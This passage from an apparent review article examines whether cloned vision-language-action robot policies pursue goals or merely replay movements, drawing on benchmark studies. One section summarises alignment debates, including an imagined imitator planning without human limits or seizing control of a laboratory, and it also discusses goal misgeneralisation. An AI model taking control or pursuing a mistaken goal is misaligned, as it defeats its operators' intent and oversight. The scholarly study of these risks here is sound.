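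The same paper derives how closely an irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle, goes with a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two equally large datasets that have nothing in common, the strength of the correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of both features within both datasets, in bits. With one camera angle and one position in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and the angle predicts the position perfectly. With four equally common angles and four positions in each, $C$ is 8 and the correlation falls to a third.

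Xing and colleagues then tested the idea on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.7, on demonstrations of one object filmed from one angle and another object filmed from a second angle. When they swapped the angles, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task it had seen from that angle in training instead of the one in the instruction. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75%, even though the new demonstrations did not show the original objects from the swapped angles. They made the camera angle a poor predictor of the task, and the policy stopped relying on it.

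More varied training data can also make a policy generalise worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero on unfamiliar combinations of task and angle. Training favours tracking the cup only if the cup moves independently of everything else in the picture.

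### Policies that agree on every demonstration

Suppose the cup appears equally often in all ten places, but always with a bowl beside it. A policy that finds the bowl and reaches next to it does as well on the training objective as one that finds the cup. *CIVIL* (2025) gives this example for a robot learning to make coffee. The two policies behave differently only once someone separates the cup from the bowl.

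*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the general problem, in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. In the paper's hypothetical example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on. The second has to rely on the view of the road, so it brakes for pedestrians.

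Testing the network on recordings kept out of training, the usual check, doesn't help here because the light goes with braking in those recordings too. In the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues added a small number to the screen showing the player's previous action. A network that could see the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving result. A policy that knew the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

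*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version of this problem in which the misleading cue is the previous action. A robot that judges its progress on a task from its own pose may be making a similar mistake.

De Haan and colleagues used more than the recordings to find out which features should matter. They trained one network that could act on any of the $2^n$ possible sets of causes among $n$ features. They then either ran the resulting policies and compared their rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed. In the driving example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and see that the driver doesn't brake.

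The same problem applies to goals. A policy working towards an open gripper above the bin would predict the operator's actions as well as one working towards a block inside it, and so might a policy that only linked images to movements. If policies give the same probabilities to every recorded action, they have the same loss, so the objective cannot favour one over another. The policy that training produces then depends on what the network learns most easily. Xing and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks learn simpler patterns first, but the simpler pattern may be an irrelevant one, such as a correlation between camera angle and action.

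### Many frames and one instruction

A VLA's instruction is supposed to tell it which result to bring about, but the form of the data gives it little reason to listen. An episode with a few hundred frames supplies a few hundred pairs of images and actions and only one instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, argue that this imbalance leads policies to ignore language. They assume that one can usually guess the instruction from the image. If a drawer is in view, for instance, the instruction probably involves opening or closing it. It follows that

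$$0\le H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\le H(\ell\mid v)\le\varepsilon$$

- $H(a\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the image is known. It is also the lowest loss that a policy without language can reach.
- $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ is the uncertainty that remains once both the image and the instruction are known, and is the lowest loss for a full VLA.
- $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image.
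- $\varepsilon$ is a small number, by assumption.

If a policy could have guessed the instruction, receiving it improves the policy's predictions only slightly. A policy that ignores language therefore has a loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher than one that uses it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that training produces the policy that ignores language. That conclusion also requires the vision-only policy to be easier to learn, which is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

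How well each frame predicts the instruction matters more than the number of frames. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share the same starting scene. If each begins with a different movement, ignoring the instruction adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to a policy's loss at the first frame, as much as ignoring the position of a cup that is equally likely to be in any of ten places. But once the arm is moving toward one of the objects, its position identifies the task. If only ten of a hundred decisions come before that point, the average added loss over the episode is about 0.23 nats.

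Newer VLAs still have this problem. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that habitually grasp the most prominent object and ignore the instruction. Their method computes what the policy would do in the same scene without an instruction, then strengthens the part of the movement that differs. On the standard LIBERO tasks, their model succeeded in 98.5% of runs, against 96.9% for π0.5, the model it was built on. With a real arm in unfamiliar conditions, they report a gain of 52.3 percentage points. One would expect a larger gain in unfamiliar conditions if policies hardly need the instruction in scenes that resemble the demonstrations.

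A policy that ignores its instruction could still be pursuing a result. It may have inferred from the scene what people usually do there, and be working towards that.

### What broad competence would imply

The main reply to the sceptic depends on varied situations, and a related theorem concerns varied goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to meet many different multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model estimates how likely each next state is, for each action in each state.

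A goal in their sense is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several sequences. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Anyone who can put questions to such an agent can then recover the model with a limited error:

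$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

- $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices.
- $\delta$ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent.
- $n$ is the maximum depth of the goals it can handle, and must be greater than 1.

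For an action that works half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 100. At depth 2 the limit is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful for a probability.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a certain grasp succeeds. They give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a left button and then succeed in at most 60 of 100 grasps, or press a right button and then succeed in more than 60. A capable agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. They repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 60, and if the agent switches buttons at around 70, the grasp works about 70% of the time. The agent's choices reveal this rate, so the agent must have had that information in some form.

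The result does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The paper that proves the theorem lists RT-2 and π0 among the agents that seem to do well without an explicit world model, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) does not meet the theorem's original assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of those assumptions.

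| Assumption | A VLA on a real robot |
|---|---|
| The environment has a finite number of states | Joint angles and object positions vary continuously |
| Every state can be reached from every other | The robot cannot unbreak a cup |
| The effects of actions do not change over time | Roughly true over short periods |
| The agent observes the whole state | The cameras miss anything hidden from view, but Cifuentes drops this assumption |
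| The policy is deterministic | Flow matching starts from random noise, but Cifuentes allows randomness if the failure rate is below one half |
| The failure rate stays below a limit on multi-step goals | No published test seems to have shown this for a VLA on the goals that the proof uses |

Oddly, as Cifuentes acknowledges, the theorem's extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is because the agent can meet the goals in the proof by moving mostly at random, and needs to know the relevant probability only for its first choice. It can also achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals instead concern what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing useful can be optimal without knowing how the world works. A robot's tasks usually concern the actual state of objects, but its operator judges the policy partly by what cameras show, so it isn't obvious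 which version applies.

Competence is the theorem's most important assumption. The assumption of finitely many states matters less, since it is a common idealisation and someone may find a version of the theorem without it. But putting a bowl on a plate when told to does not show that a policy can compare two long sequences of steps and choose the likelier one. Richens and colleagues found that the competence requirement can be loosened. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, all their trained agents failed completely on some goals, yet the recovered model was still fairly accurate when average performance was good. This is encouraging for the theorem, but that environment is much simpler than a kitchen.

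If a VLA did meet the assumptions, its policy would contain information about what its actions lead to. As Richens and colleagues point out, the policy might not use this information to choose its actions. The theorem concerns only which choices the agent makes, so a gigantic lookup table that gave the right answers would also count as containing a model. The theorem also does not show that cloning produces goal pursuit, because it assumes that the agent succeeds at goals. However, it does make it hard to hold both that VLAs are reliable at a wide range of long tasks and that they have learned nothing about consequences.

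### What alignment writers have argued about imitation

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, debated whether imitation leads to goal pursuit before anyone had built a VLA. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that people make decisions by planning, so a flexible network that imitates them well should learn something close to a planning process. The network probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a slightly wrong planner could be dangerous. For example, people plan only a limited distance ahead, and the network might learn to plan without that limit.

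In the discussion below the post, Krueger traces the worry to the idea that training prefers simple solutions, and that a planning process is simpler than something like a lookup table. Krueger also warns that the sceptical argument does not guarantee safety. Supervised learning has no built-in incentive to influence the world, but a system trained that way may still behave as if it wanted to.

In the post, Krueger gives several reasons for doubt and admits to a lot of uncertainty. Small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless, and developers could choose networks that cannot plan. The human may also have had information that the network lacks, in which case the network could learn a very different solution. One commenter added that a second network, trained to tell the imitator from the person, should detect any attempt by the imitator to seize control of a laboratory, because the person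 would never do that. Krueger replied that this argument needs an idealised detector, and did not expect one to be ready in time.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the more alarming conclusion. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an advanced imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. In response to Krueger, they say that a network has to account for all of its training data, which will be full of visibly suboptimal human planning. A network that predicted human planning in most situations and perfect planning in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

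Cohen and Hutter also respond to an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky, that a system able to simulate people reasoning about means and ends contains a reasoner that could pursue ends of its own. They reply that such a reasoner needs to be given a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of their effects, and that it then produces a plan but doesn't carry it out. This reply is weaker for robots if the goal is the operator's own. A VLA's predictions drive the motors, so if it worked out a plan in order to predict the operator, the robot would start carrying out that plan. Cohen and Hutter do not deny that imitators might reason about means and ends as people do, but they dispute the inference from human-like planning to taking over the world.

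Their case also assumes an advanced imitator that would correct its model of the demonstrator whenever a more accurate one was easy to find. The brake light example shows the limit of this assumption, because correction requires data on which the two models make different predictions. A cloned policy could acquire a mistaken goal without being unusually good at planning, because no recording contradicted it.

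Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, distinguishes two ways an AI could do impressive things. It could have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Or it could predict what a skilled person would do and then do that, which Byrnes believes is where large language models get nearly all their abilities. A commenter objected that this assumes shallow imitation, since people achieve new things by pursuing goals and a good enough imitator would do the same. Byrnes replied that language models do capture deep knowledge but cannot imitate how a person changes over a month of learning something new.

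An answer to the forum question *how would a language model become goal directed* supports the commenter's view, at least about behaviour. According to that answer, a model imitating a goal-directed person clearly produces goal-directed behaviour, which poses little danger if the person has good aims. Byrnes's two categories could therefore both apply to one policy, since copying describes how the policy learned to choose actions and outcome pursuit describes how it chooses them.

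The training data for current robots give limited grounds for worrying about long-term planning. An operator who tucks a bag into a package may be thinking only a few movements ahead, and a policy could predict those movements without anything like a long-term plan. If cloning such recordings does produce goal pursuit, the most likely goals are things like getting a bag into a package, or perhaps a wrong version of that goal.

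### What the objective can settle

The training objective gives some grounds for expecting a policy trained on widely varied scenes to do more than replay movements, because ignoring the scene would raise the loss in every batch of training data. It gives much weaker grounds for choosing between stimulus-response control, target tracking and outcome pursuit. That choice depends on recordings in which the usual movement and the result don't occur together, such as failed grasps and finished tasks. A developer could count these recordings and estimate how much the loss would rise if a policy ignored the result. Even a large increase would show only that the policy needs some way to tell those cases apart, and a learned cue might be enough for that.

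The training objective alone therefore can't settle whether these policies are goal-directed. Sceptics have to show that the policies fail when their familiar cues stop working, and their opponents have to show that the policies still succeed.

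## Tests that change the scene or the instruction

If a robot is pursuing the goal of getting a bottle into a basket, its movements should change when someone moves the bottle or asks for a different one, but stay the same when someone changes the tablecloth. A good test checks both, because a policy that replays a stored movement will also ignore the tablecloth, and a policy that falters at any change will also react when the bottle moves. Responding only to the changes that matter to the task would be evidence of goal pursuit.

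### Moving, replacing and removing the target

The researchers behind *LIBERO-PRO* tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 in the official versions that developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations. In one of the tasks the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket, and the researchers changed it in four ways:

- They replaced the dressing with alphabet soup. The arm reached for the soup and grasped it.
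- They removed the dressing. The arm made its grasping motion in the air where the bottle usually stands.
- They moved the target object. The arm headed for the old position.
- They replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters. The arm went for the salad dressing as usual.

In all four cases the arm's path stayed nearly the same as in the original task. These observations are qualitative, but the paper also measured success over 50 episodes per task. Policies that had scored above 90% on standard LIBERO scored zero or close to it when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place, and π0.5 once it was more than about 0.4. In LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none.

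The grasp in empty air is the most informative of the four, because a policy that tracked the bottle would have had nothing to reach for. It fits trajectory replay, and also stimulus-response control if the rest of the scene was enough to cue the grasp. Grasping the soup is more ambiguous, since a policy that tracks objects but recognises them poorly would do the same. The scrambled instruction is weak evidence about goals, because a person who had put the dressing in the basket every time they saw this table might do it again after hearing a garbled request. An instruction to do something else is a better test.

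The same failure occurs outside simulation. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket with a small physical arm. When a fruit was moved to a new spot, the policy ignored it and grasped where another object had stood during training. Even in familiar layouts, the policy often succeeded only if the fruit was exactly where it had been in the demonstrations.

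### Changes that should make no difference

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change and found that modest changes could lower success from 95% to below 30%. Most of these changes leave the task as it was. The preprint, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), gives success rates for each kind of change:

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
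| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT performed well with new backgrounds and lighting but badly when the arm started in a new pose. This fits the suspicion that policies use the arm's pose to choose what to do next. Rewording the instructions hardly affected it in LIBERO-Object, where it succeeded in 99.0% of runs, but it succeeded in 53.2% in LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. Its apparent tolerance of rewording may therefore come partly from being able to identify some tasks without the instruction.

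A policy can fail both halves of the test. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces the benchmark LIBERO-Gen, describes high-scoring models that don't respond to changes of meaning, yet fail after trivial changes to the surroundings. The best of them, π0.5, scored 64.0% on the benchmark's spatial test of compositional generalisation (handling new combinations of familiar elements) and 21.2% on the corresponding test for tasks.

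The early LIBERO-Plus scores are now out of date. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a success rate of 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points above π0.5. ΔWAM is a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Its developers fine-tuned it on the official demonstrations without large-scale pretraining on robot data, and it succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a changed starting pose. So a policy cloned from a small set of demonstrations can still work when the arm starts somewhere else. The developers say their method alone does not solve new viewpoints or large rearrangements of the objects, and rearrangement is the change that matters most for judging whether a policy is goal-directed.

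### How much policies need the instruction

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what the instruction contributes by training a VLA without instructions. The model combined Qwen3-VL, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, with an action module. After training on recordings of a simulated humanoid robot at a table, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

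On LIBERO, the gap depended on whether the scene gave the task away:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so a policy that always completed the same task would score 10%. These results support the argument that instructions add little to a policy's predictions when the image already identifies the task. They are evidence about the data more than about ordinary VLAs, though, because the policy in the right-hand column could not learn from language.

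In a more direct test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *When Vision Overrides Language*) removed the instruction at test time from the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs, all trained with instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of runs and π0.5 in 51.7%, compared with about 97% each with instructions. π0 dropped from 94.2% to 18.5%, either because it relied more on the instruction or because the blank input disrupted it.

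One experiment by Lian and colleagues is evidence against the idea that their model, when given no instruction, inferred from the scene what people usually want there. They trained on two large sets of real recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator with four simple tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The version with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of runs, and the version without them succeeded in almost none. The standard SimplerEnv scenes contain only the objects the task needs, so a policy that had learned what people do with a carrot and a plate could have made a good guess at the task. Lian and colleagues suggest that the model had linked actions to details of the training recordings, such as the lighting or background.

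### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues also gave the three policies new instructions that were feasible in LIBERO's existing scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 such tasks. Some ask for an object that had only been part of the background, some for a longer sequence of steps, and some for an object absent from the fine-tuning data. For both the requested task and the task learned in that scene, the researchers recorded how often the gripper touched the task's object and how often the robot completed the task.

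| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The instruction did have some influence. When Fang, Feng and colleagues amplified its effect on the robot's movement, with a method much like CofactVLA's, π0.5 completed the requested task in 21.7% of runs and the old task in 36.2%.

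A few demonstrations of an alternative task can also change the outcome. In tests on a physical arm, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and varied the number of demonstrations of the alternatives. When asked to put a cup in a basket, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials without a demonstration of that task, in two after one demonstration and in eight after two. The gain was smaller for picking out the left-hand cup of three, where successes rose from none to one to four.

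*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* reports a more precise test of what an instruction can do in a cloned policy. The robot sees a red object and a blue object, one higher than the other. During training, the word "red" went with a downward reach. The researchers then swapped the objects, putting the red one on top, and measured how often each policy grasped the correct object. The policies had seen every object and every position in training, so all the necessary movements were familiar. A random choice would be correct half the time.

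| Policy | Asked for the top object | Asked for the bottom object | Asked for red | Asked for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, got both colours wrong almost every time. A policy that ignored the instruction would have got one colour right, because it would have reached for the same object whichever colour was named. The researchers conclude that the colour word had become a cue for a direction of movement, which is a very pure form of stimulus-response control. Being-H0.5 mostly reached for the upper object, whatever the request. π0.5 often stopped partway, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements.

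The same researchers trained the three policies to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. They then asked for fries followed by a drink. Success fell to 5% for π0.5, 15% for GR00T-N1.6 and zero for Being-H0.5, and the policies tended to start with the burger. π0.5 did better when the researchers replaced a red apple with a red block in an uncluttered scene. It did not take the block in 85% of trials, so policies are not always as insensitive to changes as the one that grasped the soup.

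### When the task is already done

The fruit-basket experiment on the physical arm also resembled the finished-task test. The researchers told the robot to put the lemon in the basket when the lemon was already there, and the arm stayed still. Taken alone, this looks as if the robot was pursuing an outcome.

Another scene casts doubt on that reading. The lemon was again in the basket, but a mangosteen was on the table and the instruction was to put all the fruits in the basket. The arm often froze too, although half of the work remained. The researchers suggest that it barely moved because the image showed a half-finished task while the arm was in its starting pose. A similar conflict might have kept the arm still when the task was complete. When the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then grasped at the air where the mangosteen should have been. The stillness in the finished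 scene is therefore weak evidence that the policy recognised that the task was complete.

### Policies trained on more varied data

Most of these failures come from policies fine-tuned on a few dozen recordings per task, often with little variation in the scene. π0.7 had much broader training and was not fine-tuned for the tasks it was tested on. Ai and colleagues gave it two instructions that contradicted patterns in its training data. In the recordings of table clearing, the robot put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. In "Reverse Bussing", it had to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the developers had collected recordings only of moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

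π0.7 made much more progress on both tasks than π0.5 and π0.6. In the microwave task, it depended on subgoal images, generated pictures of how the scene should look a little later. A policy that simply did what usually happened in such a scene would have put the dishes in the tub, so these results are good evidence against scene-triggered replay in π0.7.

These results are weaker evidence of outcome pursuit. To put a plate in the rubbish bin, a policy has to find two objects named in the instruction and move one to the other, which target tracking could achieve. In the microwave task, π0.7 may not have had to keep track of the overall aim, because it was given step-by-step instructions by a person in some runs and by a separate network trained on those instructions in others. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to be sure what is new to the policy. For example,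 someone may well have put food back in a fridge while recording another task.

Varied training data seems to be part of the reason π0.7 is flexible. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. On new short tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker, the version without the most varied data did much worse.

### Reaching for the right object and missing

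A policy may also have a low success rate because it reaches for the right object but then fails to grasp it or finish the task. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured these stages separately in 50 simulated tasks based on SimplerEnv. It counted a policy's "intention" as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any moment, and also recorded whether the policy grasped the object and whether it finished the task.

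| Policy | Training before the test | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | Broad robot data, then BridgeData V2 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, without robot pretraining | BridgeData V2 as its only robot data | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | No fine-tuning for the test | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | Fine-tuned on BridgeData V2 | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |

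The two versions of π0 came close to the object in more than 90% of runs, even when BridgeData V2 contained no objects of that kind. They had more trouble with the steps that followed, and unfamiliar shapes alone did not explain this. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which is not in that dataset, more often than a carrot, which is common in it. Changing only the destination could alter how often a policy grasped the same object by up to 40%, although the grasp should have been identical.

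These figures fit target tracking much better than replay, at least for the approach to the object. However, the "intention" measure is weak evidence of intention in many of the scenes, because they contain only the object to move and the place to put it. A policy that reaches for anything small enough to pick up would score well. The measure is more informative in crowded scenes with indirect requests. When the researchers added distracting objects and described the target through common knowledge, the fine-tuned π0 came close to the right object in only 38.9% of runs. In one test, they placed a toy rabbit on the table and asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable. The policies moved the wrong object much more often than with the toy or the indirect wording alone.

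A policy that reaches the right cup and drops it could be pursuing a result but have poor motor skills, or it could be steering toward the cup with no further aim. To tell which, we have to look at what it does next.

### Replay or the wrong goal

In the LIBERO-CF tests, OpenVLA-OFT smoothly completed the old task in 78.6% of runs after being told to do something else. It might have replayed the movement that went with the scene, or it might have been working toward the old task's result, which would be goal misgeneralisation.

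The idea for these tests comes from research on agents trained by reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on video-game levels in which a coin always lay at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way. Shah and colleagues (2022) collected more examples and argued that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The coin example was convincing because the agents handled levels they had never seen, which they could not have done by repeating a stored sequence of movements. Completing a familiar task in its familiar scene, however smoothly, does not show that a robot has this ability.

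A better experiment would give the robot the new instruction and also move the old task's object. Suppose a robot has learned to put a cup in a basket, and the experimenter moves the cup and asks the robot to pick up a cube instead. If the robot reaches for the cup's old position, it is replaying. If it finds the cup in its new position and carries it to the basket, replay is ruled out. The experimenter would also have to check that the robot can reach the cup in its new position when asked to. The LIBERO policies in the tests with moved objects would mostly fail this check, so the experiment needs a policy trained on more varied positions.

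Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the old task's object from 15 of their scenes. Averaged over the three policies, success at the new task rose from 20% to 40%, and contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The old object evidently drew the robot toward it. But removing it also made the scene look less like the training scene, which could have weakened the cue for a stored movement. Moving the object separates these two explanations better because the object stays in view.

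Their trials on the physical arm come closer, because the objects' positions varied at random. After fine-tuning on demonstrations with a cup, π0.5 had to pick up a cube it had not seen during fine-tuning. It succeeded in five of ten trials, and in four of the five failures it reverted to the task from fine-tuning. A fixed movement would probably have missed the cup in some of those trials. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the cup moved and whether the 20 demonstrations had covered similar positions.

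If the robot follows the cup, it may still have only the wrong target. To show that it has the wrong goal, the experimenter could also move the basket, or add the finished-task test by putting the cup in the basket before the robot starts. A robot whose goal was to get the cup into the basket would leave it there, and might then turn to the cube.

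## What policies do after a failed grasp

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, closes its gripper on air and then reaches for the cup again. On video the second reach looks like determination to get the cup, but at least three different processes could produce it:

- In a *restart*, the policy reaches because the scene looks like the start of the task again, with the cup on the table and nothing in the gripper. It would do the same if it had never tried before.
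- In a *taught correction*, the policy repeats what someone in the training data did after a similar miss, such as opening the gripper, backing off and coming in lower.
- In a *change of method*, the policy tries something different because its last attempt failed, although no recording showed it that switch.

A restart is evidence against trajectory replay, since a replayed movement would continue to the basket. But stimulus-response control, target tracking and outcome pursuit all predict restarts. Stimulus-response control explains a taught correction just as well, with the failed grasp as the cue, although the correction can look more purposeful than a restart. Outcome pursuit predicts a change of method, which the other hypotheses have trouble explaining. The Erlangen robot's retries may have been restarts or taught corrections, because its training data included 242 recoveries. Generalist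 says its GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 models improvise corrections, which would be changes of method if their training data contained nothing similar.

### Reading progress from the arm's pose

Many policies do not even restart. Zhao and colleagues, who developed FLARE, attribute this to clean demonstrations, in which the arm's pose closely matches the task's progress, so a policy can infer progress from the pose. After a missed grasp, the arm is where it would be if it were carrying the cup, but the cup is still on the table. The demonstrations contain few or no examples of this combination, so the policy relies on the pose and continues to the basket. This is a form of causal confusion, like that of the driving network that braked only when the brake light was already on.

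Zhao and colleagues break the link in the training data. Their software builds 500 demonstrations of each simulated task from ten human ones by adapting recorded segments to new object positions. Before the first segment and between later ones, it moves the arm to a random pose, turning the gripper by up to 45 degrees and shifting it by up to half a metre. It then moves the arm in a straight line to where the next segment begins. The policy trains on this return path and the segment that follows, but not on the random movement. The training data therefore show the cup on the table with the arm in many different positions, and the arm always goes to get the cup.

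Some failures leave objects in a state that never appears in the task demonstrations, such as a cup on its side. For these failures, people recorded about 20 demonstrations of putting each object right. A separate AI model monitors the run to determine when the robot needs that skill.

The full system raised π0.5's average success on nine simulated tasks from 72.2% to 84.0%. On a physical arm, with 40 trials per task, success rose from 62.5% to 75.0% for stacking three blocks and from 45.0% to 55.0% for inserting a U-shaped block. On four of the simulated tasks, Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with only the perturbed data, without the skills for putting objects right. Average success on these tasks was 60.5% for π0.5, 70.0% for this version, and 73.5% for the full system.

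Most of that gain came from data that contained no failed grasps. This supports the diagnosis, but practice from many starting poses could also have improved the first attempt, and a success rate doesn't show how often the arm missed and reached again. Any retries that result from the perturbed data are restarts, in which the policy reaches for the cup because the cup is on the table, whether or not the arm has just missed. This is closer to tracking the target than relying on the arm's pose is, but it doesn't require the policy to register a failure.

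Peng and colleagues suspect the same cause but put much of their remedy, FoRe, outside the policy. They use force readings to split each demonstration at the point where the gripper grips the object, then train one policy to approach and grasp and another to carry and place. A third policy, for retries, starts as a copy of the grasping policy and is trained by trial and error in scenes that begin with the arm posed as if carrying the object, though the object hasn't moved. During a run, a simple rule switches to the retry policy whenever the gripper should be holding something but the sensor registers almost no force.

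On 22 simulated tasks with a suction gripper, FoRe raised the success rate of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, from 69.2% to 87.6%. On a physical arm, it raised π0.5's success rate from 48.3% to 70.0%. Peng and colleagues also tested VLA-Adapter in simulation with parts of FoRe removed. It succeeded in 76.2% of runs without retries and in 82.4% when the ordinary grasping policy handled the retries.

The grasping policy learned only from successful demonstrations, yet it could often pick up the object after a miss. The robot still needed a signal to stop carrying and go back to grasping. In FoRe, that signal comes from a force threshold, so FoRe's retries provide little evidence about whether a cloned policy responds to results by itself.

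### Recovery rates on a low-cost arm

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, measured how often policies recover without such help. The SO-101 is an inexpensive open-source arm that fails often because its motors are imprecise and its joints are loose. Yu and Qiu recorded 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of four tasks, which were moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. They fine-tuned three VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA) and trained ACT, an imitation policy without vision-language pretraining. Each policy had 20 trials per task, for a total of 320. A recovery meant that the policy returned to a workable state after a failure and continued the task unaided.

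| Policy | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate | Failed trials with a repetition loop | Failed trials with a state mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 / 26 | 30.77% | 91.43% | 45.71% |
| Wall-X | 8 / 39 | 20.51% | 100% | 61.54% |
| ACT | 2 / 31 | 6.45% | 92.45% | 98.11% |
| SmolVLA | 1 / 31 | 3.23% | 94.44% | 70.37% |

In a repetition loop, the policy repeats movements or goes back and forth without making real progress. In a state mismatch, it carries on as if an earlier step had worked, for instance by making the motion of transporting an object it had failed to grasp. Many failed trials showed both.

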